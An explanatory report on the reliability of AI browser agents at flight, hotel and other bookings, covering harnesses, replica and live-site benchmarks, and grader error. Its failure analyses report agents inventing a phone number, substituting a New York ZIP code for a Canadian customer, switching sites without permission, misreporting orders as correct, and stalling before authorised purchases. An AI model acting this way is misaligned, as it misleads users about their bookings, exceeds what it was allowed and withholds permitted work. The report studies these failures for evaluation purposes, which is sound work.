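# How reliably AI browser agents complete flight, hotel and other consumer bookings

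## What a browser agent does when it books a trip

A browser agent is an AI model, together with its supporting software, that completes tasks by operating websites. It clicks, types and scrolls as a person would, following a request in ordinary language such as "find us a hotel in San Diego for the first week of May and book it". Such agents are now consumer products. OpenAI launched dots, a personal assistant, in September 2026 and said it can make travel arrangements, CBS News reported in *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*. On 2 December, OpenAI extended dots to ChatGPT Plus subscribers worldwide (*Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*). Dots can now sign in to websites with a password manager, according to Ortiz (2026) in *Dots opens up*, and Plus users in the United States can approve and complete purchases inside ChatGPT through a feature named Wallet.

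Software can also buy from a seller through a direct interface, which takes structured requests and bypasses the web pages. Jiang, Xi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that public interfaces often support only search and lookup, so a travel site may provide flights and prices this way but handle seats, bags and refunds only on its web pages. An agent has to use the website for the rest of the booking.

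### Observing a page and acting on it

According to Jiang and colleagues, most web agents repeat a cycle in which they observe the page, choose an action, carry it out and observe what changed. Each pass through the cycle is a step. To enter a departure date, the agent might click the date field, see that a calendar has opened on December, click forward to May and then choose the 3rd. The agent has to interpret the page again at each of these actions, which a person would barely notice as separate.

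The model controls the browser by sending requests to the harness, the software that shows it the page, carries out its actions and sets its limits. In Anthropic's *Browser use tool*, a developer's guide to controlling a browser with Claude models, a request names an action, such as a left click, and a target. The developer's application performs the click in its own browser and returns the result. This repeats until the model replies in text instead of requesting another action.

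An agent can neglect the last part of the cycle, observing the result. Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, a companion guide, warns that Claude sometimes assumes an action succeeded without checking, and suggests instructing it to take a screenshot and evaluate the outcome after every step. Checking takes time and money, so Claude can also request several actions at once, such as a click on a search box, a typed query and the Enter key. The harness runs them in order and stops at the first failure, because the model planned the later actions assuming the earlier ones would work. Since a batch can carry a purchase through several actions, Anthropic tells developers who want a person to confirm important actions to make that check before each action in the batch.

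OpenAI goes further in its developer guide and recommends that its GPT-6 Astra model write short programs to control the browser. One program can contain loops and conditions as well as clicks, so a step count means little unless you know how much the harness allows the model to do in each step.

### Screenshots and page structure

Harnesses differ in how they present the page to the model. Some send a screenshot, and the model chooses a point on it for the harness to click. *OS-Omni* (2026), which tests agents on desktop, mobile and web software, uses only screenshots in its main protocol because they are available everywhere, whereas many applications provide no clean description of their controls.

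Agents that work from screenshots have obvious trouble with small targets. Vardanyan (2025), in *Building Browser Agents*, gives the example of calendars with day cells 24 pixels across. In October 2025, Vardanyan tried OpenAI's Atlas browser on such calendars. It often failed to select the right day, sometimes after several minutes of trying. That observation is more than a year old and comes from the founder of a company with its own browser agent, but the difficulty is easy to understand because the cell for 10 May sits a few pixels from the cells for 9 and 11 May. A screenshot also shows only the visible part of the page. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) notes that an agent relying on screenshots may have to scroll to find a button that an agent reading the page's structure has already received.

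The harness can instead send the model the page's structure as text. Raw page code is usually too long. Vardanyan found that a single text box for a weight took more than 100 lines of code. Browsers also maintain an accessibility tree, a compact description of the page for screen readers. In that tree, the same box and its heading took two short entries. Each entry gives a control's role (such as button or text box) and its label. The harness can add a reference number, so that the model can specify item 3 instead of a point on a picture. Anthropic advises using these references where the tree is usable, because they still work after a layout shift that would make coordinates miss.

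The tree depends on the site's developers labelling their controls carefully, and many do not. Vardanyan describes unlabelled date-picker buttons, and pop-up windows that the tree does not show as covering the page, so the agent clicks something behind them. References also expire when the page changes. For these reasons, systems increasingly combine the two methods. Anthropic's browser tool supplies both, and the model falls back on screenshots and coordinates for anything the tree leaves out, such as an interactive map drawn as a single image.

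### Memory, and why runs have limits

A booking produces far more text than a model can usefully keep from page to page, so the harness has to discard some of it. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) describes a harness that gives the model, at every step, the user's instruction, its last action and any error, the page's address, and a filtered accessibility tree. When the conversation would exceed 26,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models process text), the harness replaces the oldest turns with a short summary of facts. The model would still have the trip's budget, which is part of the instruction, but it would lose a fare it saw on the first airline's site twenty pages earlier unless the summary included it.

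Jiang and colleagues estimate that booking travel or checking out online can take tens of interactions, and that work across several sites can take more than a hundred. Developers therefore cap the number of steps, the time or the cost. The sample programs have low default limits, with Anthropic's stopping after ten rounds and OpenAI's after twenty. *ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a test of everyday tasks on live sites (the real websites that customers use), allowed 30 minutes per task, while the median time for a person was under four and a half minutes.

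Runs have a limit because an agent can otherwise repeat a useless action indefinitely. In one ClawBench run, a model setting up a meeting poll got the same error message on 125 of its 163 turns and did not fix the cause before time ran out. However, if a limit stops a run just after payment, it may leave a booking that the user does not know about.

### The Boston to San Diego booking

Suppose two adults want a browser agent to book them flights from Boston to San Diego on 3 May 2027 and back on 10 May, for under $900 in total. They also want a refundable hotel for the seven nights, for under $1,600 in total including tax. The booking has ten stages.

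| Stage | What the agent does in the example | Can a mistake still be undone without cost? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Settle the request | Establishes what the user left open, such as bags, flight times and hotel area | Yes |
| 2. Choose a site | Picks an airline, a hotel or an online travel agency | Yes, but the choice affects the cancellation terms later |
| 3. Get in | Loads the site, passes any check for automated visitors, signs in if necessary | Yes, though a new account remains |
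| 4. Search and filter | Enters cities, dates and two adults; filters for refundable rooms | Yes |
| 5. Compare | Works out full prices and sets them against the two budgets | Yes |
| 6. Enter traveller details | Types names, birth dates and contact details | Yes for the booking; the site may already hold the data |
| 7. Refuse extras | Declines insurance, paid seats and similar offers | Yes |
| 8. Review | Checks names, dates, totals and terms on the last page before payment | Yes, for the last time with certainty |
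| 9. Pay | Commits the flights and the hotel, normally as two purchases | Only if the cancellation terms allow it |
| 10. Store the confirmation | Saves both booking references and the cancellation deadlines | The booking stands, but a lost deadline can cost money |

Some of the most expensive mistakes begin at the first stage. An agent that reads a $900 flight budget for two travellers as $900 each could spend up to $1,800 and report that it had kept to the budget. It would not notice the mistake on later pages because it would be checking prices against the wrong limit.

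Comparing offers takes more arithmetic than is obvious from the request. A room at $210 a night costs $1,470 for seven nights, which is within budget unless taxes and fees exceed about 9 percent. Many search pages show a nightly rate, so the agent has to open the offer to find the full total. Extras can also raise the price. Two round-trip fares of $430 come to $860, but a $20 seat charge for each traveller in each direction raises that to $940, so an agent that compares prices correctly still fails if it then accepts the seats.

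### Where a mistake becomes an order

Finding a suitable flight is a read-only task, in which the agent only finds or compares information. Booking it is a state-changing task because it alters something on the seller's side, such as an order or a reservation. The change happens when the browser sends the seller the final request, which commits the order or reservation. The user sees only a button with a label such as "Pay now" or "Complete booking". Many products put an approval step just before the final request, where the agent must stop until the user agrees.

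Zhang and colleagues provide some evidence that mistakes before this final message do not place an order. Their software let agents use live sites freely and blocked only that message. They then examined 177,687 other messages of the types that can change data on a server. Of these, 464 contained words such as "submit", "checkout" or "payment", and the researchers inspected them by hand and found that none had caused an irreversible action. The finding applies better to ordinary purchases than to unusual ones, because the researchers had excluded tasks in which they could not identify a single message that committed the transaction.

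Even when an agent can undo a mistake, some harm can remain. OpenAI tells developers to treat typing sensitive information into a form as sending it. If the agent enters a passport or card number on the wrong site, closing the page does not retrieve the number.

After payment, the terms of sale determine whether a booking can be cancelled and refunded. For flights booked a week or more before departure, US regulations require airlines either to hold a reservation at the quoted fare without payment or to allow cancellation without penalty, in both cases for at least 24 hours, according to the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations. A couple leaving on 3 May would have to book before 26 April to be safely covered. The US Department of Transportation's *Guidance on the 24-hour reservation requirement* also presents the hold and the free cancellation as alternatives. An airline that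 offers the hold need not refund a ticket that the agent has already bought, so the agent or the customer has to check which option the airline offers before paying.

Vanden Bos (2025) explains in *What Is the 24-Hour Rule for Airline Tickets?* that the rule works differently for tickets from online travel agencies. If the agent did choose a refundable hotel rate, the couple can cancel the room until the deadline in the rate's terms. If it picked a cheaper non-refundable rate for the same room, they may lose everything they paid.

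### Being able to book, and booking every time

An agent is capable of a task if it can complete it at all. It is reliable if it completes the task nearly every time, and one good demonstration establishes only the first. The usual measure is the success rate, the share of all runs that complete the task correctly. Two further measures separate the ideas more sharply. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs of the same task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If each run succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

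pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k = p^k.

An agent that succeeds 80 percent of the time has a 99.97 percent chance of succeeding at least once in five runs (pass@5) and about a 33 percent chance of succeeding in all five (pass^5). Pass@k is useful for a flight search, because a user can repeat the search and keep the best answer. Repeating a purchase five times may produce five sets of tickets, so pass@k is a poor guide to whether to hand over a booking.

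Bookings with more steps are harder to complete reliably. If a booking took 60 steps, and an agent had a 99 percent chance of getting each one right and couldn't correct its errors, it would succeed about 55 percent of the time. At 99.9 percent per step, it would succeed about 94 percent of the time. Real agents can do better than this because they can notice a wrong date and change it, but they can also do worse because one misreading of the request can affect many steps.

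Researchers disagree about how to make browser agents more reliable. Jiang and colleagues argue that better models do not consistently bring reliable automation, because clicks are too small and ambiguous a unit of work, and they want websites to offer whole operations such as "search for flights" instead. Vardanyan emphasizes the harness and argues that the model's capability is not what limits performance. Both are recommending their own designs. Zhang and colleagues ran eight models in the same harness on 153 everyday tasks on live sites. The best, Claude Sonnet 4.6, completed 33.3 percent, and the weakest completed 3.3 percent. That tenfold difference is hard to reconcile with Vardanyan's claim about model capability, although the models tested are older than those on sale in December 2026.

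## How a test decides whether a booking succeeded

Every success rate depends on how the testers decided which runs succeeded. A run that ends on a page reading "Thank you for your booking" may have reserved the wrong room. Testers mostly use one of three graders. A program can compare the site's stored data with what a correct booking would have left there. A person can review the record of the run, which usually contains screenshots, the agent's actions and its final message. A language model, called an LLM judge, can review the same record.

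The program needs access to the seller's data, which testers normally have only on a site they run themselves. On live sites, they need other evidence. In ClawBench, Zhang and colleagues blocked the final request. *Odysseys* (2026) scores live-site tasks against rubrics of about six items each.

### Replica sites and the REAL benchmark

A replica site is a working copy of a commercial website, built for testing. Garg, Caples and colleagues built eleven for *REAL*, including Staynb (modelled on Airbnb) and FlyUnified (modelled on United Airlines), and wrote 112 tasks to carry out on them. Prices, availability and the date are fixed, so every agent faces the same site.

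The replica sites keep their data in the browser's local storage, a small store that a web page can write to. When the agent finishes, a program compares the storage before and after the run and checks the changes against a list of expected values. For a hotel, the list might contain the property, the two dates and the number of guests. Every value has to match exactly or the run fails. *PersonaCUABench* (2026), which reuses some of these tasks, gives two examples of what the checkers test, that an order includes a pizza and that it costs less than $30. For tasks that ask a question, an LLM judge marks the agent's answer against a rubric. A few tasks are deliberately impossible, such as booking a flight that does not exist, and the agent should report that it could not do them.

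The user is already signed in on these sites, and the researchers left out CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to block automated visitors. A pass on FlyUnified is therefore evidence that an agent can search for a flight, fill in the forms and pay, but not that it could sign in to a real airline's site or get past its CAPTCHAs.

In the researchers' own harness, the best model in 2025 was Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking, which completed 41.07 percent of the tasks. GPT-4o completed 14.29 percent, and people limited to three minutes per task completed 96.42 percent. Stanford AIMS Lab's longer list of scores, *REAL*, ranges from 13.51 percent for GPT-4o to 74.73 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. It includes no models that are current in December 2026.

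That list is hard to use as a ranking. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking appears on it twice, at 41.07 and 71.79 percent, and the two scores probably come from different sets of tasks. The list covers 233 tasks, with some results missing, and AGI Inc's *AGI SDK*, the software that runs the benchmark, contains two versions of the task set. The higher score cannot come from a single attempt at each of the original 112 tasks, because 80 passes would give 71.43 percent and 81 would give 72.32.

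### What an end-state check misses

A checker tests only the conditions its author wrote down. In *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, Abrich (2026) took correct runs from two benchmarks, planted an error in each, and tested whether the checkers caught it. They caught every omission or wrong value that left a wrong result, but were much worse at catching extra changes. In one AppWorld task, the agent must request money from coworkers who owe a share of a dinner, and a run that sent one of the requests twice still passed. WorkArena's checker, when it ran once after submission, passed all 36 valid test runs that filled in a form field nobody had mentioned.

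A travel test would have the same gap if its checker looked for a matching reservation without counting how many there were, so an agent that reserved the hotel twice would pass. Abrich designed the errors after reading the checkers' code, so the results don't measure how often agents make them. Agents do sometimes make them: in 29 failed runs from AppWorld's own baselines, the agent issued the same payment request twice. Adding one line that counts the new requests fixed the dinner task.

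Checkers also mark successful runs as failures. For *AgentRewardBench*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) had experts review 1,302 runs from five web benchmarks. The benchmarks' own rules passed only 55.9 percent of the runs that the experts judged successful. When the expected answer was "Acadia National Park", one rule rejected a full sentence that named the park.

In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) reviewed 150 runs that benchmarks had scored as failures and judged 15.3 percent of the verdicts wrong. In 10.7 percent of the runs the agent had done the task, and in 4.7 percent the task was broken. They found wrong verdicts in 5 of 23 runs from WebArena, which partly matches the text of answers, and in none of 24 from WorkArena, which checks stored records. These samples are small, but they suggest that a reservation, which has definite fields,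 is easier to check than a written answer.

*WAREX* (2025), however, used an LLM evaluator for all 112 REAL tasks because its researchers considered it more accurate than REAL's storage check. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) also notes that REAL has no automated test of whether its tasks can be completed. If a task is broken, every agent loses a point for it.

### People and language models as graders

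A human reviewer can notice problems that no rule covers, such as an insurance charge on the payment page. But a reviewer who has only the record of the run sees what the agent's browser displayed, and a screenshot of a confirmation is weaker evidence than the reservation itself. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026) tells its reviewers to rely first on the site's stored data where they have it, then on screenshots, and not to let the agent's own account override either.

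Human graders also overlook things. For *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) asked annotators to grade runs and then showed them an LLM judge's reasoning. The annotators changed 16.6 percent of their verdicts on whether the task was done, nearly always from success to failure, because the reasoning included something they had missed.

An LLM judge's accuracy depends heavily on what the tester shows it. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, planted faults in the runs of a simulated support desk. A judge that saw only the request and the final reply could not detect faults that left the reply unchanged. When Mohammadi told the same model to check each step, it caught all of those faults and raised no false alarms in 100 correct runs. A judge of bookings is unlikely to do that well, because a travel site is much less tidy than a support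 desk with scripted steps.

Judges can also be too quick to accept an agent's account of what it did. In one run that Lù and colleagues describe, the user asked the agent to buy a box of cereal. The agent only added it to the cart, but the judge recorded a purchase. The researchers tested twelve judges, and the experts found that at least 30 percent of the runs each judge passed had failed.

Judges built on newer models pass fewer failed runs, but they still pass some. Rosset and colleagues tested the judge that comes with WebVoyager, a benchmark of tasks on live sites, on 140 runs that people had already graded. With GPT-4o, the judge passed 45 percent of the failed runs and rejected 24 percent of the good ones. With GPT-5.2, it passed only 10 percent of the failed runs but rejected 44 percent of the good ones. Their own judge writes its criteria before it sees the run, picks out the most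 relevant screenshots for each criterion, and separately checks for things the user did not ask for. It passed 1 percent of the failed runs and rejected 32 percent of the good ones, but they had developed it on those same 140 runs. In a fairer test, on 106 separate runs from Online-Mind2Web, another collection of live-site tasks, it passed 8 percent of the failed runs and rejected 31 percent of the good ones.

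A grader also passes fewer failed runs when it can inspect the application. In *VeriCUA* (2026), a grader that worked from images passed 15.4 percent of failed runs in a test on Android phones and 27.9 percent in a test on desktop software. A grader that inspected the application itself halved both rates, but it reached no verdict on about a fifth of the runs.

A judge's observations help only if the scoring system uses them. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied a food-ordering agent in commercial use. In one batch of 100 conversations, the automatic check reported no failures, while human reviewers found 23 defects. The judge had often detected such problems. In a larger set of conversations, it wrote 114 notes about faulty carts or confirmations, but filed 113 of them under "brand voice" because its form had no category for them. The check that could block a release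 did not read the form.

### The right hotel at a non-refundable rate

Suppose a couple asks for a refundable room, and the agent reserves a suitable San Diego hotel for two adults from 3 to 10 May, at a total of $1,480, but picks the non-refundable rate. The run is a failure, but everything on the confirmation page looks right, and any of the three graders could pass it.

| Grader | Passes the booking if | Catches the mistake if |
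|---|---|---|
| End-state check | It compares only hotel, dates, guests and price | The replica site stores the cancellation terms and the checker tests them |
| Person | They look at the confirmation page and it leaves out the terms | The record shows which rate the agent chose, and they look for it |
| LLM judge | It relies on a final message such as "Booked, within budget" | "Refundable" is a separate criterion and the judge receives the screenshot that shows the rate |

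Near misses like this one get past real checkers. *Veritas* (2026) audited 146 tasks from τ²-bench, a test of customer-service agents, and found 33 whose official check rejected an agent that did nothing but accepted one that did almost the right thing.

Graders also need a rule for which conditions matter. Rosset and colleagues ask whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. They assume that users will usually accept a restaurant table booked through a different site, but not a warranty they never asked for. The refundable rate is an easy case because the couple asked for it, but the tester still has to list it as a condition before grading starts.

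### The Emergence WebVoyager audit

Results on live sites are also hard to compare because testers change the tasks and the rules. In *Emergence WebVoyager* (March 2026), Akkil, Allaham and colleagues audited WebVoyager's 643 tasks on 15 sites and listed eleven shortcomings, five in how the tasks were written and six in how different teams had run and graded them.

Some of the tasks were ambiguous. One told the agent to "book" a highly rated hotel near the Louvre, although the intended task was only to find one. An agent that stopped before payment could pass or fail depending on how the grader interpreted "book". More than 75 tasks contained dates that had since passed. Teams replaced them with dates of their own choosing, which changes how many months an agent has to click through in a calendar. The tasks did not require the agent to stay on the intended site. Some tasks depended on the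 time of day, and about 15 percent, such as finding the men's 100-metre world record, hardly needed a browser.

The teams' methods differed just as much. Some counted a CAPTCHA as a failure, and others did not say how they treated one. Many did not report the country they ran their tests from, though sites change their layout and language by location. Browser Use, which makes browser-agent software, dropped 55 tasks as impossible when many were only difficult. It also had people recheck the runs that its automatic grader had failed or could not decide on, but not the ones it had passed, so the rechecking could only raise the score.

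Akkil and colleagues proposed a revised set of 535 tasks with stricter rules. Each task names its website, and a script sets the dates relative to the day of the test. A person may step in only to solve a CAPTCHA, and the tester may repeat a run only after an outside problem such as a site outage. Two people grade every run against written criteria, and they agreed 95.9 percent of the time.

Under these rules, OpenAI's Operator, a browser agent from January 2025, succeeded on 68.6 percent of tasks, compared with the 87 percent OpenAI had reported on WebVoyager. The two tests used different tasks, so the gap doesn't show that OpenAI's figure was wrong. The audit had replaced easy tasks with harder ones, and OpenAI had removed an unknown number of tasks from its own test. Emergence AI, where most of the auditors work, also makes a competing agent. But a difference in grading alone can produce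 a gap this large. When Rosset and colleagues regraded 593 WebVoyager runs by an agent based on GPT-5, its success rate fell from 90.6 to 71.0 percent, though their judge is strict and the true figure may lie in between.

The average also obscures large differences between sites. Operator completed every task on Apple's site but only 35 percent of those on Booking.com, the result most relevant to travel. The revised Louvre task on Booking.com requires the agent to find a hotel but not to reserve it.

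### What judge errors do to a score

The effect of a judge's errors depends on how good the agent is. Let s be the true success rate, a the share of failed runs that the judge passes, and b the share of good runs that it fails. Then

reported rate = s(1 − b) + (1 − s)a.

Suppose a judge passes 10 percent of failed runs and fails 5 percent of successful ones. If an agent succeeds in 40 of 100 runs, the judge passes 38 of those and 6 of the 60 failures, so the reported success rate is 44 percent. If the agent succeeds in only 5 of 100, the judge passes about 5 successful runs and 9 or 10 failed ones, so the reported rate is about 14 percent and two thirds of the runs it passes are failures. The errors cancel out at a true success rate of 67 percent, and above that the reported rate is too low.

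The table applies the same formula to the error rates that Rosset and colleagues measured on their 140 runs.

| Judge | Passes failed runs | Fails good runs | Reports a true 5% as | Reports a true 40% as | Reports a true 90% as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 10% | 5% | 14% | 44% | 87% |
| WebVoyager judge with GPT-4o | 45% | 24% | 47% | 57% | 73% |
| Judge by Rosset and colleagues | 1% | 32% | 4% | 28% | 61% |

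The WebVoyager judge would pass half the attempts of a nearly useless agent. The stricter judge would give a good agent a mediocre score, but that mistake is safer for someone deciding whether to let an agent use their credit card.

The chance of at least one such error grows with repeated runs. If the judge in the worked example makes errors independently from run to run, an agent that never succeeds has a 41 percent chance of at least one pass in five runs, and one that always succeeds has only a 77 percent chance of passing all five.

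If the error rates are known, a tester can reverse the formula, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out:

s = (reported rate − a) / (1 − a − b).

A reported 44 percent then becomes (0.44 − 0.10) / 0.85, or 40 percent. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating the error rates from a sample that people have also graded. That sample should include runs by the agent under test. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) shows that a judge's error rates can change with the runs it grades, so a correction based on one agent's runs may be wrong for another agent.

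## How often agents finish purchases, reservations and trip plans on live sites

The leading browser agents meet roughly 70 to 80 percent of the conditions in long tasks on live sites, according to Browser Use's *Best model for browser agents* (2026), a ranking last updated on 29 October. Every model attempts the same 180 tasks, and an LLM judge scores each run from 0 to 100 against a weighted rubric.

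| Model, at its best setting | Score | Model cost per task | Median minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 81.3 | $1.92 | 14.3 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 79.0 | $1.26 | 8.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 77.9 | $10.77 | 8.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 75.0 | $2.35 | 11.8 |
| Browser Use's own agent | 72.9 | $0.11 | 9.2 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 72.0 | $5.19 | 17.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.8 | $4.72 | 19.0 |

The ranking has no results for Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 or Gemini 4. Browser Use, which sells browser-agent software, ran its own agent in a different harness from the other models, so that agent's results are not directly comparable with theirs.

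These scores give partial credit, so they are higher than success rates would be. Suppose the rubric for the San Diego trip had six equally weighted items and the agent missed only the refundable room. It would score 83, higher than any model in the table, but the couple would have the wrong booking. *Odysseys* reports both measures. Claude Opus 4.6 met 68.9 percent of the rubric items on average but met every item in only 44.5 percent of tasks. Browser Use publishes neither this kind of success rate nor a separate score for purchases.

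More reasoning does not always improve scores. GPT-6 Sol scored 79.4 at its high reasoning setting and cost $1.86 per task. At the maximum setting, it scored 71.5, took about twice as long and cost $4.71 per task.

Two studies from earlier in 2026 give much more detail about individual runs, although newer models have replaced the ones they tested. ClawBench covers purchases, reservations and other tasks that change data on a site. Odysseys covers long research and planning tasks that end before a purchase.

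### How ClawBench tests a purchase without completing it

To build ClawBench, Zhang and colleagues asked participants to list websites they use regularly and suggest things to do there. Annotators turned the suggestions into 153 tasks on 144 live sites, including shopping, reservations, job applications and insurance quotes. The researchers left out paid subscriptions, tasks that require a phone code or government ID, and payments they could not safely stop, so the benchmark lacks some of the obstacles in ordinary bookings.

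Before any agent was tested, a person completed each task in the same recording setup, identified the final request, and noted its web address, type and required fields. During each agent's run, a browser extension and a monitoring program checked the requests leaving the browser. When a request matched those details, the software saved its contents and blocked it. In the human runs, the software blocked the final request every time and never blocked ordinary navigation.

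In ClawBench, the agent starts with files about a fictional customer, including an address, a date of birth and a working email account. It also has a card that the seller will decline. The instructions state that the customer has authorised everything and that the agent should proceed without asking for confirmation, so ClawBench tests agents without an approval step.

An LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, then decides whether the run passed. It compares the agent's run with the person's, using video, screenshots, network traffic, the agent's messages, a log of its browser actions and the blocked request, if there was one. The agent may take different steps from the person if it reaches an equivalent result. It must try to pay with the card even though the payment will fail. If a CAPTCHA stops the agent, the run fails.

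People regraded the runs of two models and agreed with the judge on 93.5 percent of Sonnet 4.6's runs and 85.0 percent of GPT-5.4's. Sonnet 4.6 graded its own runs and passed 33.3 percent of them, slightly fewer than the 34.6 percent that the human graders passed, so there is no sign that it graded itself too leniently.

A pass does not always mean that the agent sent the order. Eight models each attempted every task once, for a total of 1,224 runs, and the published success rates work out to 215 passes. The software blocked a final request in only 111 runs, so at least 104 passes ended without one. Under the rules, an agent can pass by doing everything correctly up to a permitted stopping point, such as a site that requires phone verification during sign-up. That is a fair way to grade an agent that has no phone, but a real customer who stopped there would have no order.

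### Scores and costs on ClawBench

No model completed more than a third of the tasks. The table gives the travel results as numbers of tasks, calculated from the published percentages. It also gives the cost per pass, which is each model's total cost divided by the number of tasks it passed. A tool call is a request from the model to the harness, for example to click something or read the page.

| Model | All 153 tasks | Travel tasks | Cost per task | Cost per pass | Median tool calls |
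|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33.3% | 3 of 13 | $7.51 | $23 | 61 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 26.1% | 4 of 13 | $1.02 | $4 | 37 |
| GLM-5 | 24.2% | 0 of 13 | $0.64 | $3 | 61 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 19.0% | 4 of 13 | $1.55 | $8 | 60 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.3% | 1 of 13 | $1.68 | $9 | 63 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.8% | 2 of 13 | $3.34 | $34 | 39 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6.5% | 1 of 13 | $1.91 | $29 | 4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 3.3% | 0 of 13 | $0.11 | $3 | 16 |

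The same models scored much higher on established tests. Zhang and colleagues compare Sonnet 4.6's 33.3 percent with its 72.5 percent on OSWorld-Verified, a test of desktop software, and 66.4 percent on WebArena-Verified, which uses self-hosted websites. Unlike those test environments, live sites often need to keep automated visitors out.

All eight models failed on the same 68 of the 153 tasks, and they never all succeeded on the same task. At least one model completed each of the other 85 tasks (56 percent), far more than any single model completed. A customer could not safely get those extra successes by giving the same purchase to several agents.

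Qwen 3.5 and Gemini 3 Flash tied for the best travel score, completing 4 of 13 tasks (30.8 percent). With so few tasks, the ranking of the models on travel means very little. One more success would have raised a model's score by almost 8 points. Four successes are consistent with a true success rate from about 13 to 58 percent, and GLM-5's zero is consistent with a rate as high as 23 percent.

The number of travel successes is uncertain because the paper's main results give Gemini 3 Flash four and Sonnet 4.6 three, while a more detailed breakdown gives each two. Zhang and colleagues treat the main results as authoritative. In the breakdown, Sonnet 4.6 also completed 10 of 16 shopping tasks, so ordinary online shops may be easier for agents than travel sites, but the samples are too small to be sure.

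A newer version of the test checks both whether an agent sends the right kind of final request and whether the contents of that request match the instruction. In May 2026, the best agent on the leaderboard that Zhang and colleagues maintain for 130 newer tasks on 63 sites scored 18.5 percent. It sent the right kind of request in 63 of the 130 tasks, but the judge confirmed that the contents were correct in only 24. An agent that sends a food order to the wrong address, for example, gets no credit. If bookings go the same way, a user who sees that an agent has submitted one knows little about whether its details are correct.

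It is unclear which model achieved this result. The leaderboard lists it as owl-alpha, while the release notes from ClawBench (2026) name GLM-5.1 in a different harness. There was also little outside confirmation. Steel.dev, which tracks results on agent tests, noted that most of the scores it listed for the original 153 tasks came from the researchers' own paper.

### How ClawBench runs failed

Failed runs often took more tool calls than successful ones. Sonnet 4.6 made a median of 64 calls when it passed and 120 when it failed. For Gemini 3 Flash, the medians were 45 and 74. The longest failure reached 354 calls. Many of these failed runs kept retrying a blocked page or a form that would not go through. The tool-call counts leave out runs that never started, which probably explains why Sonnet 4.6's failures still took less time, with a median of 9 minutes compared with almost 12 for its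 passes.

Runs also ended differently depending on the model. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite stopped acting in 131 of its 153 runs. GLM-5 was still working at the 30-minute limit in 69 runs. GPT-5.4 ended 85 runs itself, often before doing anything on a website.

For six of the eight models, many failures occurred at the final confirmation, when the agent reached the page with the "Submit" or "Place order" button but did not press it. Zhang and colleagues call this hesitation. The instructions had already authorised the purchase, so an agent that stops there is no use to a customer who wants it to complete the whole task. If the customer is watching, this is much less serious than most failures, because they can check the order and press the button themselves.

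Some of this apparent hesitation may come from the test interrupting the agent. In the researchers' main example, Sonnet 4.6 was buying skincare products from a shop named Soko Glam. It put a cleanser and a serum in the cart, went to the checkout and was halfway through typing the street address when the run ended, after less than three minutes. The blocking software had reacted to a preliminary message with an empty address field. The harness can end a run when it blocks a request, so it may have ended this one.

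The researchers read 26 of Sonnet 4.6's failed runs closely and found several kinds of problem, sometimes more than one in the same run:

- Checks for automated visitors stopped eight runs.
- Seven ended before the final submission.
- Five got stuck while signing in or creating an account.
- Four contained the wrong version of a product.
- Three repeated actions without getting anywhere, including one on Airbnb that made 1,204 browser actions before time ran out.
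- Two contained invented information.

The wrong-product category needs some caution. In the researchers' example, the customer wanted a Big Mac and a 20-piece box of McNuggets from DoorDash. The agent ordered a 20-piece box, but the judge marked this wrong for not being two 10-piece boxes, apparently because the human had ordered it that way. Sonnet 4.6 reported that both items were correct, but the run failed regardless, because its order request lacked the cart's ID number and DoorDash could not have accepted it.

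Invented information is harder to catch because the order can still go through. On a form for the charity Make-A-Wish, Sonnet 4.6 made up a phone number that wasn't in the customer's files, and the judge passed the run. On an airline's website, the same mistake could keep the traveller from hearing about a cancelled flight.

Another passing run has a similar problem, although the researchers present it as a good recovery. Qwen 3.5 was getting car insurance quotes from Insurify for a customer in Toronto. The site serves the United States and rejected the Canadian postal code, so the agent entered 10001, a New York ZIP code, and continued through about 40 screens to a page of quotes for a driver in New York. A careful assistant would have told the customer that the site could not help.

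Agents also changed sites without permission. When one could not get past the checks on Zillow, it started searching on another rental site. Others used DoorDash or SkipTheDishes instead of Uber Eats. If an agent switched from an airline's site to an online travel agency, the cancellation terms could change without the customer knowing.

The way agents type and click probably makes them easier for sites to recognise. Their keystrokes were 3 to 16 milliseconds apart, compared with 191 to 271 for people, and they clicked without moving the mouse. Yet the agents were slow overall. Sonnet 4.6's median run took about ten minutes, more than twice the human median.

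### Planning and comparing in Odysseys

Agents do considerably better at the stages of a booking before payment, which are mostly searching and comparing. *Odysseys* tests agents at these stages across several live sites with 200 tasks, 38 of them involving travel and tourism. It excludes purchases, form submissions and tasks that need a login.

To create the tasks, the researchers recruited 248 people in the United States and Britain, who labelled 2,380 episodes from their own Chrome histories. The researchers discarded vague or impossible episodes, kept 696, and had GPT-5.4 combine related ones into 90 longer tasks. They wrote 30 more tasks themselves and selected another 80 hard ones that GPT-5.4 had drafted. The final instructions average 272 words and are longer and more explicit than most people's requests, so they leave the agent less to work out than a user who just asks for "a nice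 hotel near the beach".

Each task has 3 to 12 rubric items. For example, one item in a task about planning a trip to Japan requires the agent to correctly determine whether a Canadian passport holder needs a tourist visa. An LLM judge checks each item separately using the screenshots and actions from the run, and a task counts as a success only if every item passes.

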